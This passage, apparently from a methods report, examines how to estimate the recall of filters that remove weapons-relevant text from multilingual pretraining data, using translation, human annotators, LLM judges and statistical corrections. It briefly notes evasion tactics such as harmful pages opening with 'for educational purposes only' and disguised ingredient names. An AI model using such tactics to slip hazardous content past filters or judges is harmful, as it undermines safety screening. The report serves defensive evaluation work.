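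Many of the disagreements were about borderline cases. When only scores of 4 or 5 counted as harmful, agreement on the Igbo and Swahili answers rose to between 90% and 95%. Part of that rise is due to chance agreement, which increases when fewer answers count as harmful. Still, the rise suggests that translation is less of a problem for flagrantly harmful documents than for borderline ones.

The choice of translator also affected the labels. Nawal and colleagues repeated the test on 312 of the Igbo and Swahili answers with Microsoft's translation service. The labels for the original and both translations matched for 60% of the Igbo answers in the first experiment and 86% of the Swahili answers in the second. A developer could translate each document with two services and ask a fluent speaker about those that get different labels.

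The results look better in languages that translation systems handle well. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, an LLM judge compared the helpfulness of answers in Chinese, Korean or Thai, and translating the answers into English first hardly changed the averages. Over 2,700 comparisons, the individual results before and after translation had a correlation of 0.78, so many verdicts changed but the changes cancelled out. We can't rely on that in a hazard filter test, because the estimate may depend on two or three target documents, and losing one changes it a great deal.

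In both studies the reader was a language model. A virologist might do better, because they would notice an odd sentence in the middle of a protocol and could ask what the original said. They might also do worse, because they would have no access to the original.

### Fluent speakers answering simpler questions

A fluent speaker without weapons expertise can't say whether a document would help someone build a weapon, but can say what it is about, whether it gives instructions or only describes something, and whether it lists quantities or equipment. The developer then decides which combinations of answers send a document to an expert. For example, the developer can label a page about football with no instructions as harmless without expert review.

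People answer simple questions very consistently. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) asked chatbots in eight languages to write articles based on false claims, and native speakers recorded whether the chatbot complied or refused. Annotators agreed on 97% of an initial sample of 100 answers. The native speakers in Nawal's study had the harder task of scoring answers for harmfulness on the five-point scale. They gave exactly the same score as GPT-4o for 85% of the answers in English, 81% in Chinese and 78% in Hindi. The two studies aren't strictly comparable, because the first measured agreement between people and the second measured agreement with a model, but the higher figure for the simpler question is unsurprising.

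Some checks don't require knowing the language. *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2022) audited 205 collections of web text from five large public datasets to see whether each contained real sentences in the intended language. At least 15 had no usable text, and people could easily spot such problems in languages they did not speak. A developer could use the same kind of check to clean up a sampling frame, but it would not help with the labels, because labeling a page requires understanding what it is about.

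Speakers may also make judgments they weren't asked to make. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which government AI institutes tested two chatbots in ten languages. Annotators in Canada assessed the Cantonese answers by Canadian law, under which T. S. Eliot's poems are out of copyright, so a prompt meant to elicit piracy became an innocent request. Some annotators in the exercise changed their minds when they read the same prompt again. It is therefore safer to ask speakers what a document contains and use the written definition to decide whether it matters.

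This method can miss documents whose danger only a scientist would notice. A speaker who knows neither subject may give identical answers about a paper on growing a livestock vaccine strain and a paper on growing a more dangerous organism. If the rule sends both to an expert, the only loss is time. A document that disguises its subject, for instance by using kitchen names for its ingredients, is harder to catch because the speaker may honestly report that it is about cooking.

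Outside speakers have to see the sampled documents, and how much sensitive text this exposes depends on the sample. In the stratified example, the low-scoring group needs the most labels and is the least sensitive. Its 9,978,000 documents contained 40 targets, so a random 3,000 of them would almost certainly contain none, and the speakers would mostly read about shopping and sport. The 1,000 documents from just below the threshold contained 8 targets, so a developer might want to keep those in-house.

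### Pairing an expert with a speaker

When a weapons expert is paired with a speaker of the language, the expert reads the machine translation while the speaker has the original open. The expert asks about anything that looks odd or incomplete, such as whether a word is the usual one for a piece of equipment or whether the original gives a number. Together they have both of a native expert annotator's skills, but they can miss details that the expert doesn't think to ask about and the speaker doesn't think to mention.

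That limit probably determines which errors the pair makes. They should do well on a document that looks suspicious in translation, because the speaker can resolve the doubt. If the translation looks innocent, they should do little better than the expert alone, because neither has a reason to look more closely. A sensible routine would have the speaker summarise the original in a few sentences before seeing the translation, and the expert compare that summary with the translation.

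Working in pairs is also slow. If a document takes ten minutes, 1,000 documents take each person about 167 hours, or roughly a month of full-time work. Pairs therefore make the most sense for documents that another person or tool has already flagged.

Pairing a speaker with an expert also creates a security risk. Over a month of work, the speaker learns from the expert's questions which details the expert considers important, and would not learn this from the documents alone.

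No published study seems to have tested such pairs on hazardous text, but a developer could do so in a language that has native experts, such as French or German. The developer would give the same few hundred documents to an English-speaking virologist paired with a French speaker and to French virologists working alone, then compare the labels. A good result in French would not guarantee one in Igbo, where the translation is worse and the expert depends more on the speaker.

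### LLM judges

An LLM judge is a language model that reads each document along with the written definition and returns a label. No other substitute for native experts could affordably label hundreds of thousands of documents in a small language, and if the developer runs its own model, no outsider sees the material. The quality of the labels in a given language is much less clear.

In the ten-language exercise, each institute compared an LLM judge's labels with those of people who read the language. The labels differed on 18.9% of the chatbot answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin Chinese, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. They differed on no more than 5% in English, Swahili, Malay and Cantonese.

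The order is strange, because one would expect a language model to read Japanese much better than Swahili. Some of the differences may come more from the tests than from the languages. Prompts that try to trick the chatbot into ignoring its rules caused the most disagreement in every non-English language where the institutes used them, and the Cantonese test did not include any. Most languages also had only a few annotators, so a strict reader in one country and a lenient one in another would produce the same pattern. Vij and colleagues recommend blind testing in future. If the annotators could see the judge's verdict, that probably raised agreement.

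A single rate of disagreement also doesn't show whether the judge accepted harmful answers or rejected harmless ones. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are harmful, and a judge disagrees with the annotators about 10. Its sensitivity is 50% if it accepted 10 harmful answers, but 100% if it rejected 10 harmless ones. In the exercise, the most common disagreement was that the judge accepted answers in which the chatbot began with a warning and then gave harmful information. A judge might likewise miss a weapons-relevant web page that opens with a safety notice or with "for educational purposes only".

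Other studies tested whether a judge is consistent with itself. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave five models the same items in 25 languages and treated each language version as a separate labeller. Fleiss' kappa averaged about 0.3. If two labels were equally common, any two language versions of an item would get the same label about 65% of the time. Consistency was worst in low-resource languages, and neither larger models nor multilingual training reliably improved it. The best model, GPT-4o, reached a kappa of only 0.54 on a yes-or-no task.

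A judge can give consistent verdicts across languages and still be wrong in all of them. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) tested a judge on six multilingual datasets with known answers. On the dataset where its verdicts were most consistent across languages (kappa 0.55), it was right 56% of the time. On the dataset where it was most accurate (74%), kappa was only 0.24. Since the content is the same in every version, inconsistent verdicts prove that some labels are wrong, but consistent verdicts are only weak evidence that the labels are right.

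Agreement between model judges depends at least as much on what they are judging as on the language. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six models assess about 350 chatbot answers in English and in translation into five other languages. For answers about violence and other crimes, the models agreed on whether an answer was safe about 90% of the time. Corrected for chance with a statistic similar to kappa, their agreement ranged from 0.42 in Telugu to 0.61 in French. For advice in regulated fields such as finance, raw agreement was 74% to 79%, but the corrected figure was slightly below zero in all six languages, meaning the models agreed no more often than chance would predict.

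Weapons-relevant documents probably resemble the financial advice more than the violence, because they tend to be calm and technical, and most text like them is legitimate. But when Vishnubhotla and colleagues looked more closely at one model, they noticed that it was better at identifying what an answer contained than at detecting a missing warning. That weakness may matter less for a hazard filter, whose definition mostly concerns what a document contains.

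Some studies found much better agreement. In Khan and colleagues' study, LLM judges matched the native speakers' labels more than 85% of the time in most languages, but clearly less often in Igbo. However, the judges only had to decide whether a chatbot had complied or refused, which is easy, and one answer was much more common than the other. One of the chatbots complied with more than 97% of the requests in Nepali, so a judge that always answered "complied" would have matched nearly all of those labels.

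*Who Pays More for Safety?* reports a stronger result. It compared its judge with one native speaker per language on about 100 pairs of answers, and kappa was 0.66 in English, 0.65 in Chinese and 0.63 in Korean. So a judge can agree with people about as well in another language as in English, at least when the language has plenty of training data and the question is which answer is more helpful.

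Most of these judges are models from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones may well be better, but different models' labels still differ. Nawal and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro, a later model from another company, relabel answers in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. Its labels matched GPT-4o's on 73% to 86% of the answers, depending on the language, and it labelled fewer answers harmful than GPT-4o did in all four. So an estimate of the miss rate in Lao would depend on which company's model labelled the text, and without Lao speakers there is no way to tell which model is right.

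Researchers often skip that check. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used LLM judges in several languages or in languages with few resources. Of these, 23 compared the judge with people or known answers in at least one language, sometimes only English. One paper built a judge for five languages but tested it against human ratings only in English, where a check was least needed. Eight papers reported no check at all, and 15 used judges from a single model family. The review left out papers in which a model labels existing text, which is what a model would do in a hazard filter test.

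The problem of shared errors that came up with Rathi and Radford's classifier also applies to filters. If the judge resembles the model that labelled the filter's training data, the filter and the judge may miss the same documents, which would make the estimated recall too high. Using a judge from another model family helps, but two families trained on much the same web text may still miss some of the same documents.

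### Dividing one sample among them

The substitutes have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to combine them. The sample in the stratified example has 4,000 kept documents, with 1,000 from just below the threshold and 3,000 from the rest. Outside speakers could answer the simple questions about the 3,000, and an LLM judge could read all 4,000 in the original and in translation. The developer's own experts would then read translations of the 1,000 documents from just below the threshold and of any others that a speaker or the judge had flagged. If there are 150 others and each of the 1,150 documents takes three minutes, the experts need about 58 hours. They would pass the doubtful cases to a pair.

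The number of targets this misses among the 3,000 depends on whether the speakers and the judge miss the same ones. If each flags 80% of the targets and their misses are independent, together they flag 96%. If both miss the same 20%, such as the documents that use slang for ingredients, together they flag only 80%.

The sample will contain too few targets to measure the judge's sensitivity, but the developer could plant known ones. Suppose a pair confirms 50 of the target documents that the filter removed, and someone mixes these into the documents that the judge reads. If the judge flags 45 of them, its estimated sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% interval from about 79% to 96%. This estimate is probably too high, because the filter caught those 50 documents, and the ones it missed are likely to be harder for the judge too.

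The developer could plant ordinary papers on livestock disease or pesticide chemistry among the speakers' documents and count how many the speakers report as science. This would at least show whether they are still paying attention after reading many unrelated pages. Planting confirmed targets instead would defeat the purpose of giving the speakers the harmless part of the sample.

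## Correcting for label errors and working without certain labels

Suppose an LLM judge reads all 9,998,000 kept documents in the invented language, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. The judge flags 180 of the 200 target documents that the filter missed. It also flags 0.1% of the harmless documents, or about 9,998. A developer who counted every flagged document as a miss would report about 10,000 missed documents instead of 200, and a recall of 7% instead of 80%.

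The judge's misses distort the count much less than its false alarms do. A judge that misses half of the targets can at worst halve the count, but false alarms grow with the number of harmless documents. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the same problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels daily samples of posts to estimate how often users see content that breaks the rules. They calculate that if 0.1% of views go to such content, a false alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of the measured violations false. In the invented language, the elusion rate is only 0.002%, so at the same false alarm rate 98% of what the judge flags is harmless.

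### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Epidemiologists face this problem when they screen for rare diseases. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of prevalence, and explained how to adjust it. The observed rate of positives consists of true ones and false ones:

$$\text{observed rate} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{true rate} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{true rate})$$

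Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

In the invented language, the judge flags 10,178 of 9,998,000 documents, or 0.1018%. The formula turns this into a true rate of 0.002%, or 200 documents. This estimate is correct only because we assumed that the developer knows the judge's specificity exactly. The table shows how the estimate changes if the true specificity is 99.9% but the developer's figure is slightly off.

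| Specificity the developer assumes | Estimated missed targets | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|
| 99.89% | −912 | impossible |
| 99.90% | 200 | 80% |
| 99.91% | 1,312 | 38% |

An error of 0.01 percentage points changes the estimate by about 1,100 documents, more than five times the number the developer is trying to estimate. Negative estimates like the one in the first row are common. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, raise this problem for COVID-19 surveys and object that the correction treats sensitivity and specificity as known when researchers have only estimated them.

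Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt the correction to LLM judges and include that uncertainty. They estimate the judge's error rates from a calibration set, which both people and the judge have labelled. If the judge reads every document, so that no sampling error remains in the observed rate, the variance of the corrected rate is roughly

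$$\frac{1}{(s_0+s_1-1)^2}\left[(1-\theta)^2\,\frac{s_0(1-s_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{s_1(1-s_1)}{m_1}\right]$$

where *θ* is the true rate, *s*₁ and *s*₀ are the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of target and harmless documents in the calibration set. When *θ* is tiny, the term for sensitivity almost vanishes. In the invented language, 50 known targets are enough to keep its contribution to about 19 documents either way. By contrast, 10,000 known harmless documents still leave a margin of about 6,900 documents from specificity. Estimating specificity to within 0.01 percentage points would take about 384,000 harmless documents, and that precision, as the table shows, is still too coarse.

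The method works well when the outcome is common. In simulations with a judge of 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, Lee and colleagues found that their 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. But they also examine when it is better to use human labels to calibrate a judge than to estimate the rate directly. On a benchmark of chatbot comparisons, none of the seven judges they tested was good enough to make calibration the better choice. By their formula, a judge with 90% sensitivity would be worth calibrating in the invented language only if it flagged fewer than about one in 70,000 harmless documents, and the judge in the example flags one in 1,000.

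The correction also fails if the judge can barely read the language. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that when a test flags true cases and non-cases equally often, the correction's denominator is zero and the test provides no information about prevalence. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the interval can widen sharply as a judge approaches that point.

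### Checking every positive

The developer doesn't need to know the judge's specificity if it works in two steps. The judge screens all the kept documents, and the developer's experts then read a translation of each one it flags. At three minutes each, the 10,178 flagged documents take about 509 hours, or three months of full-time work for one person. If the experts make no mistakes, the judge's false alarms add to this workload but don't affect the estimate of recall. The experts would then confirm 180 targets, and the estimate would be 800 out of 980, or 82%.

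A developer using a judge for screening should accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer targets. Dobi and colleagues made the opposite choice at Pinterest, tuning their prompts to produce few false alarms because they normally report the model's labels without correcting them. In one policy area, the majority vote of three models then had a false alarm rate 2.7 percentage points below a human reviewer's, but caught 5 points fewer of the violations. With a more suspicious prompt, a judge might have a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 99%, and flag about 100,000 documents. The experts could read a random tenth of those and would find about 20 targets. That implies the filter missed roughly 200 documents in total, with a 95% interval from about 120 to 310. If the judge missed nothing, the filter's recall would be between 72% and 87%.

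The experts will also make mistakes. Only 1.8% of the 10,178 documents are targets, and people tend to overlook positives when they are rare. Epping and Caplin (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, studied this on a platform where people label medical images. They recommend raising the share of positives among the practice items on which labellers get feedback, and asking for a probability instead of a yes or no. The experts could also wrongly confirm harmless documents. If they did this for 1% of them, they would add about 100 false targets to the 180 real ones, but a second expert could recheck all 280 in two days.

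Nobody rechecks the targets that the judge failed to flag, and these misses make the filter look better than it is. The true recall is 80% in every row of this table.

| Judge's sensitivity | Missed targets that experts confirm | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 180 | 82% |
| 50% | 100 | 89% |
| 20% | 40 | 95% |
| 0% | 0 | 100% |

The bottom row is realistic. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model that checked the work of AI agents handling transactions. It reported no defects in one batch where human reviewers confirmed 23. No correction helps in such a case, because a count of zero stays zero when scaled up.

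When the judge does flag something, the developer can divide the confirmed number by the judge's sensitivity. Here, 180 divided by 0.9 gives the correct 200. But a test with planted documents will probably overstate that sensitivity. If the developer believes the sensitivity is 90% but it is actually 45%, the experts confirm 90 targets, the developer scales this up to 100, and recall appears to be 89%.

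### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines many model labels with a small number of trusted ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced it and tried it on several scientific datasets. In every application, the interval calculated from the raw model labels missed the true value. Their method takes the average model label over all documents and corrects it with a random sample that people have also labelled:

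$$\text{estimated rate} = \text{average model label over all documents} + \text{average of (trusted label} - \text{model label) in the sample}$$

Labels are 1 for a target document and 0 for a harmless one. A false alarm in the sample therefore contributes −1 to the correction, and a miss contributes +1.

This needs no separate estimate of sensitivity or specificity, but it is also unreliable when targets are rare. Suppose experts label a random 3,000 of the kept documents in the invented language. On average, the sample contains three of the judge's false alarms, and each one lowers the estimate by about 3,333 documents. The developer would estimate 180 missed targets if the sample contained exactly three false alarms, about 3,500 if it contained two, and about −3,150 if it contained four.

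Using the judge here makes the variance of the estimate about 50 times what it would be with the 3,000 expert labels alone. A later version of the method, PPI++, multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight chosen to reduce the variance. In this example the best weight is about 0.02, which makes the estimate nearly the same as one from the expert labels alone.

Prediction-powered inference would be more useful after the two-step check, because experts would already have removed the false alarms and the sample would only have to account for the 20 targets that the judge overlooked. A sample of 3,000 would almost certainly contain none of them, though, so the upper bound would still be the wide one given by the rule of three.

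Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, tested the method on a rare class, 223 fraudulent transactions among 142,404. With about 3,560 labels, the 95% intervals from prediction-powered inference contained the true rate 92.1% of the time, the same as with plain random sampling. For three methods that used the model to choose which transactions to label, the figure was only 63% to 82%. Wu and colleagues suspect the cause was fraud that the model rated as unlikely to be fraud, since it gave 39 of the 223 cases a probability below 1%. The model-guided methods rarely sampled those cases, and runs that found none of them underestimated both the fraud rate and the uncertainty in their estimates. Fraud was still almost 80 times as common in this dataset as missed targets are in the invented language.

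The trusted labels must come from the language the developer wants to measure, because the correction assumes that the judge makes the same errors in the sample as in the rest of the corpus. If the judge wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless documents in English and 0.1% in the invented language, a developer who used the English correction would remove only half of the false alarms, and would estimate about 5,200 missed documents and a recall of 13%.

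Judges behave differently across languages. In *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026), a small judge model trained in English gave scores that correlated with reference scores at 0.838 in English, 0.766 in Spanish and 0.586 in Basque. Training the same model in Basque raised the Basque correlation to 0.728. Another model reached 0.765 in Basque even when trained in English, so the size of the gap depends on the judge, and a developer can't rely on someone else's results to estimate it.

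Even within one language, the sample has to be drawn at random or with known selection probabilities. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference is biased if targets are more common in the calibration set than in the documents under test, as they would be in a set of 50 targets and 50 harmless documents. The Rogan–Gladen correction still works in that case, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets.

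### Capture–recapture

If no trusted random sample exists, the developer can turn to capture–recapture and estimate recall from the overlap between two searches.

Suppose the filter finds 800 targets in the invented language and a second method finds 500, and experts have confirmed all of them. The two lists have 400 documents in common.

| | Second method found it | Second method missed it |
|---|---|---|
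| Filter removed it | 400 | 400 |
| Filter missed it | 100 | unknown |

The filter removed 400 of the 500 documents on the second list, so its estimated recall is 80%. If the two methods work independently, they both missed 400 × 100 / 400, or 100 documents, and the language has 1,000 targets. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) uses the same reasoning to estimate how many papers two people both missed when searching the literature for a survey.

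*Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) states the assumption behind this, that each item is equally likely to be found. Documents don't meet that assumption. A paper full of Latin species names is easy for almost any method to find, and a forum post in slang is hard for most. Suppose half of the 1,000 targets are easy to find and half are hard.

| | Easy | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
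| Target documents | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Filter finds | 500 | 300 | 800 |
| Second method finds | 375 | 125 | 500 |
| Both find | 375 | 75 | 450 |

Because both methods favour the easy documents, the overlap is 450 instead of 400, and the filter's recall appears to be 90%. The usual margin of error, about two points either way, would exclude the true value of 80%.

The error disappears if the developer can tell easy documents from hard ones and estimate each group separately. The filter found all 375 easy documents on the second list, so its own count of 500 easy documents is taken as complete. It found 75 of the 125 hard ones, or 60%. Since it found 300 hard documents overall, the estimated number of hard documents is 300 divided by 0.6, or 500, and the total is again 1,000. In practice the developer would have to use rough groups, such as scientific papers and forum posts, or translations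 and native text, and some difference in difficulty would remain within each group.

It also helps to choose a second method that finds documents in a way unrelated to the filter. For example, a developer could follow the references in native-language theses, or ask librarians for lists of old technical manuals, and then count how many of the confirmed targets the filter removed. If the second method favours documents that the filter tends to miss, the overlap will be too small and estimated recall too low, which is better in a safety test than an estimate that is too high.

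### Latent-class models

Unlike capture–recapture, which needs someone to confirm what each method finds, latent-class models need no confirmed labels. They treat each document's true status as unobserved, or latent, and infer the detectors' error rates from how often the detectors agree.

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, worked out the standard case, with two tests and two populations. There are six unknowns: the sensitivity and specificity of each test, and the prevalence in each population. Each population also supplies three independent numbers, because its members fall into four groups (both tests positive, both negative, or one of each) that must add up to the total. Six numbers are just enough to solve for six unknowns, on three assumptions:

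- the two populations have different prevalences;
- each test has the same sensitivity and specificity in both;
- the tests make their errors independently of each other, once we know whether the person has the disease.

Hui and Walter applied this to two skin tests for tuberculosis, given to 555 people in a US school district and 1,322 in a study at a state sanatorium. Without using data on who had the disease, they estimated its prevalence at 2.7% in the first group and 71.7% in the second. They also estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. These estimates were close to the miss rates of 3.0% and 3.3% found in an earlier study, which gave both tests to 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture.

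The method has had more mixed results with classifiers. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) tried it on two models that classify breast tumours. Three of the four estimated error rates were within about three percentage points of the actual rates. The fourth estimate was 31.0%, but the actual rate was 21.1%.

A developer could take an LLM judge and a separate classifier as the two tests, and the removed and kept documents as the two populations. The prevalences would differ widely, at 40% and 0.002%. But the second assumption would fail, because the targets in the kept documents are the ones the filter missed, and those are probably harder for the other detectors too. Using English and the invented language as the two populations would fail for the same reason. Splitting the kept documents by subject would avoid comparing removed targets with missed ones, but the judge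 would probably raise more false alarms on biology papers than on shopping pages, and prevalence would be tiny in both groups.

The third assumption is the hardest to meet. Hui and Walter considered it reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but two detectors that learned about weapons-relevant text from English documents have the same basis.

Suppose 500 of 1,000 targets resemble English papers, and each detector catches 90% of those. The other 500 use native terms, and each detector catches 10% of them. Each detector therefore finds 500 targets, a recall of 50%. Both detectors find 405 of the first kind and 5 of the second, so the overlap is 410. Even with no false alarms, a latent-class model would estimate that each detector has a recall of 82% and that the language has only about 610 targets. The model would also fit the counts perfectly, so checking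 its fit would not reveal the error.

If two of three detectors share errors, a latent class model can take their agreement as evidence that both are right, so it overestimates their accuracy and underestimates the third's. *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests* (Torrance, 1994), a thesis on medical tests, examined the effect of such dependent errors. For a hazard filter, the two might be English-trained detectors and the third a list of search terms written by native speakers. If the list finds targets that both English-trained detectors miss, the model could treat those finds as false alarms and underestimate the accuracy of the only detector that works on native text.

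Latent-class models may still be better than trusting a single judge completely. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, a simulation study, found that wrongly assuming independence biased the estimates and produced intervals that missed the true values too often. But the results were much better than those from treating one imperfect test as the gold standard.

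### How much detectors share their errors

Models from different companies can still make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models choose the better of two answers and compared their mistakes. Five open-weight models, each given two prompts, produced ten judgments per item. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten judgments contained about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Three stronger models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

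*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models share more of their errors, as do models from the same developer. The same-developer pattern was weak among the strongest models Hossain and colleagues tested, where pairs from different companies were about as correlated (0.42) as pairs of Google's models (0.40). The correlation between a strong model and a weaker open-weight one was only 0.07. A developer looking for a second detector might therefore learn more from a weaker model than from another company's best one, though the models in this test were choosing between answers, not finding hazardous documents in a small language.

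Even a different type of model may make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with two specialised grading models and found that the LLM judges also made nearly all of one grading model's confident errors.

Some newer methods relax the independence assumption. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) sorts the labellers into at least three groups. Labellers in the same group may share errors, but the groups must be independent of each other, and the method includes a diagnostic test for this independence. The paper suggests using different model families as groups, but the results above cast doubt on their independence. It also suggests a group of human annotators, who can be useful even if they are less accurate than the models. Fluent speakers who answer simple questions about each document would fit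 that role, although a disguised recipe could fool both them and the models.

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops the independence assumption, on the grounds that language models share training text, benchmarks and alignment methods. The data then give only a range of possible answers. For a hazard filter, the upper end of the range is easy to calculate. In the capture–recapture example, experts confirmed 900 different targets and the filter had removed 800 of them, so its recall cannot be above 89%, however much the two methods have in common. If native speakers suggested search terms that turned up another 60 targets, the upper end would fall to 83%. The lower end has to come from a random sample, and with 3,000 clean labels from the kept documents it would still be about 7%.

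## Tests on trained models and predictions for unmeasured languages

Every method so far depends on labelled documents. A developer can avoid labelling by training a model on the filtered data and asking it questions whose answers appear mostly in hazardous text. If the model answers many of them correctly, the filter probably missed some of that text. The developer can translate the questions, so the test seems to need only a translator for each language, not a virologist.

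### WMDP and the filtered models

The test questions usually come from WMDP, which O'Brien's and Chen's teams both used. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes 4,157 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Academics and consultants wrote them at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each question. Publishing questions about how to build a weapon would be dangerous, so these cover related knowledge, such as research that leads up to a dangerous step or one component of an attack. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. A high score is harder to interpret, because a model can know the facts without being able to combine them into a working plan.

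O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered text and tested them on the biology questions. For one filtered model, they removed every document that the keyword list flagged. For the other, they did the same in the main phase of training, but in the final phase they removed a flagged document only if the classifier also scored it above the threshold. This cut removals in that phase from 9.4% of documents to 5.0%.

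| Questions | No filter | Keyword list only | Classifier added in final phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| 405 with answer shortcuts | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| 868 without shortcuts | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| 1,076 asked without showing the options | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |

Both filters clearly lowered the score, but part of the unfiltered model's 52.8% comes from shortcuts in the questions rather than knowledge of biology. Always picking the longest answer would score 46%. To find questions with such shortcuts, the researchers showed three other models the options without the question, and set aside the 405 questions that all three still answered correctly. On the other 868, the two filtered models ranked in the opposite order. The gap between them is less than one point, which is too small to distinguish the two filters because each score has a margin of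 error of about three points.

For the last row, the researchers presented each answer separately and calculated the probability the model assigned to it as a continuation of the question. They counted the most probable answer as the model's choice. Both filtered models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing.

The question format therefore changes how effective the filter looks. The keyword list removed 47% of the unfiltered model's gain over guessing on the questions without shortcuts, and all of that gain when the options were hidden. The training data was the same in both cases, so at most one of these figures could match the filter's recall, and there is no particular reason to expect that either does.

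A low score can also mean that the model performs poorly on multiple-choice tests in general. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by training an unfiltered and a filtered model on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both gained about two points on the questions without shortcuts, so the gap between them barely changed. The check matters more in a language the model handles poorly, where weak language ability could cause a wrong answer to a question about viruses. A developer would need to compare the model's score with its score on harmless biology questions in the same language.

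### Why the score is not recall

To turn a score into recall, the developer has to know how much a model learns from each document the filter misses. Suppose a model trained on unfiltered text scores 45%, and one trained with a perfect filter would score 27%, slightly above guessing because ordinary biology helps with some questions. If the model trained with the real filter scores 33%, it has kept 6 of the 18 points, or a third of the gain from weapons-relevant text.

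| If the gain is proportional to | Share of target documents that got through | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| the number of documents | 33% | 67% |
| the square root of the number | 11% | 89% |
| the square of the number | 58% | 42% |

The square root would fit if many documents repeat the same facts, because a model would then learn most of those facts from the first few documents. The experiments by Shilov's team and by Rathi and Radford suggest this pattern, since the first few misses did the most damage. The square would fit if a model has to see a rare fact several times to learn it. Both are plausible for weapons-relevant text, and different facts may follow different curves.

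The 27% is also a guess, because nobody has a perfect filter to train with. If ordinary biology alone were enough to score 31%, the model would have kept only 2 of 14 points, and recall in the first row would be 86% instead of 67%.

A developer could measure the curve by training several models, each on data that lets through a different known share of the target documents. Training one of O'Brien's models took about 15,600 GPU-hours, or five days on 128 high-end chips, and the project's pretraining runs were done under a $476,000 compute contract. At that rate, a five-point curve for one language would take about 78,000 GPU-hours, and a single run for each of 50 languages would take about 780,000. Both estimates are for models much smaller than the ones leading developers release.

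Even then, a small language's leak might not show up in the score. Suppose a language holds 1% of the corpus's target documents, and the filter misses all of them but catches all of those in other languages. With the numbers above, the leak would raise the score by 0.2 points if the gain is proportional to the number of missed documents, and by 1.8 points if it is proportional to the square root of that number. Both gains are within the three-point margin of error.

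### Which language leaked

O'Brien's models learned from an English corpus, so any text the filter missed was in English. With a multilingual corpus, the developer also has to work out which language the knowledge came from. Asking the questions in each language does not reliably show this, because models carry some of what they learn from one language to another.

Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, measured how much knowledge carries over between languages. They fine-tuned models from three families on a set of facts in one language at a time, using 27 languages, and recorded how much the training raised the probability, on a scale from 0 to 1, that the model gave to the correct answer.

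| Language of the question | Language of the answer | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| The language of training | The language of training | +0.82 |
| Another language | The language of training | +0.47 |
| Another language | The same other language | +0.09 |

If a model learned a procedure from Swahili documents, a developer who tests it only in English may find almost no sign of that knowledge. So a low English score does not show that the filter worked in Swahili.

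Testing in Swahili as well makes the leak easier to detect, but a correct answer still doesn't show which language's documents the model learned from. The middle row shows that a model can still recall part of what it learned when the language of the question changes, and some facts can be recalled even when both languages change. Suppose a model scores 40% in English and 33% in Swahili. The filter may have missed English documents, and part of that knowledge carried over into Swahili. Or it may have missed documents in both languages, and the model scores lower in Swahili because it reads Swahili less well. The scores fit both explanations, which require different repairs to the filter.

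Skow and colleagues taught models the facts through fine-tuning, and facts learned in pretraining may spread differently. It is also unclear which row a WMDP question belongs to, because the prompt includes the answer options.

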